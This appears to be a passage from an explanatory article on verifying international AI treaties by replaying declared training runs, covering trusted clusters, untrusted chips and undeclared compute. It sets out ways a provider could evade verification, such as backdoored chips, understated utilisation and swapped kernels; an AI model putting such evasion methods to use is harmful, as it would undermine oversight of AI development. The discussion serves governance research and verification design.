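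Whichever method the parties choose, they need to agree on what happens after a mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest beginning with a request for clarification. If that doesn't settle the matter, the verifier could replay more segments or interview more staff, then ask for access that the treaty wouldn't normally allow, such as reading the code. In extreme cases, it could demand that the provider switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This could be very expensive, so the parties would first need to rule out a faulty chip as the cause of the mismatch.

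### Secret weights and untrusted chips

To replay a segment, the verifier needs the provider's weights, data and code, which a developer may consider its most valuable secrets. In Baker and colleagues' version of a trusted cluster, the verifier supplies and operates the chips, while the provider controls the space around them. The provider can block radio signals, search people as they leave, and limit how much information comes out.

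States may not trust each other's chips. A verifier can most easily match the provider's results bit for bit by using the same model of chip, but if the provider's country designed or made that chip, it could contain a backdoor that makes a falsely reported training segment pass. The verifier could avoid this risk by using its own country's chips, but then even an honest provider's results would differ from the verifier's.

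Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier run the segment on the provider's type of chip, then have the provider convert the code to run on the verifier's own chips. If the results roughly agree, a backdoor can't have changed them much. For a fully deterministic program, the results would have to agree exactly, which would require arithmetic that gives the same bits on both types of chip.

The verifier could also emulate the provider's chip in software. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, so replaying a 1% sample this way would take about 100 times as much compute as the original run.

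### Computation that nobody declared

If a provider declares one training run honestly and carries out a forbidden one elsewhere, every segment of the declared run will still replay correctly. Shavit therefore wants governments to track advanced chips from the factory onwards and keep a register of their owners.

The register would be incomplete. Shavit notes that many older chips lack the security features needed for logging, and governments may not be able to locate them. Some chips would also need an exemption, because firmware can't yet reliably distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling. Replacing old chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

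A provider could also hide work on chips that it has declared. Baker and colleagues propose to compare the chip time that the declared runs should have taken with the time that the chips were active, which power meters could show. The calculation is

expected chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. In the example above, the provider declares a utilisation of 50%. If it really achieves 60%, it finishes in 2.45 million chip-days instead of 2.94 million. It can use the other 490,000 for a secret run about a fifth as large as the declared one. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high utilisation, but this may leave an honest, less efficient provider unable to account for all its chip time.

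A wide numerical tolerance could make it easier for a provider to hide undeclared work. The provider could declare slow deterministic kernels, run faster ones whose results fall within the tolerance, and use the time it saves for that work. Exact replay would usually expose the switch because the faster kernels would give different bits.

### Replay in treaty proposals

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. They would use replay mainly alongside sensors that measure how hard the chips are working, because replay checks the declared runs and the sensors are meant to detect undeclared ones. The other approaches use security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool replay as an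 open research problem.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use limits on training compute as one of their main examples. They accept that many of the ideal technical methods aren't feasible yet, but argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them if governments allow it. Inspectors could count chips, but they couldn't see from the outside which data a model was learning from. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report, a verifier would benefit from knowing where AI chips are, how developers use them, and what the resulting models can do. Replaying a declared training run mostly helps establish how developers used the chips.

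*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics to keep its conclusions robust, according to IAPS, a research group whose staff contributed to the report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, says that an ideal scheme would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. To meet that standard, replay depends heavily on a trusted cluster that neither side can misuse.

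Researchers at MIRI, a nongovernmental research institute, have also drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can continue safely.

No government appears to have adopted replay as a required check on training runs. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies they discuss had yet to be built or stress-tested. In April 2026, Harack was still writing in *AI Verification* about what new verification tools could do. Developers could try the method without waiting for a treaty. Shavit suggests that they publish hashed transcripts of their large training runs and help other companies check them.
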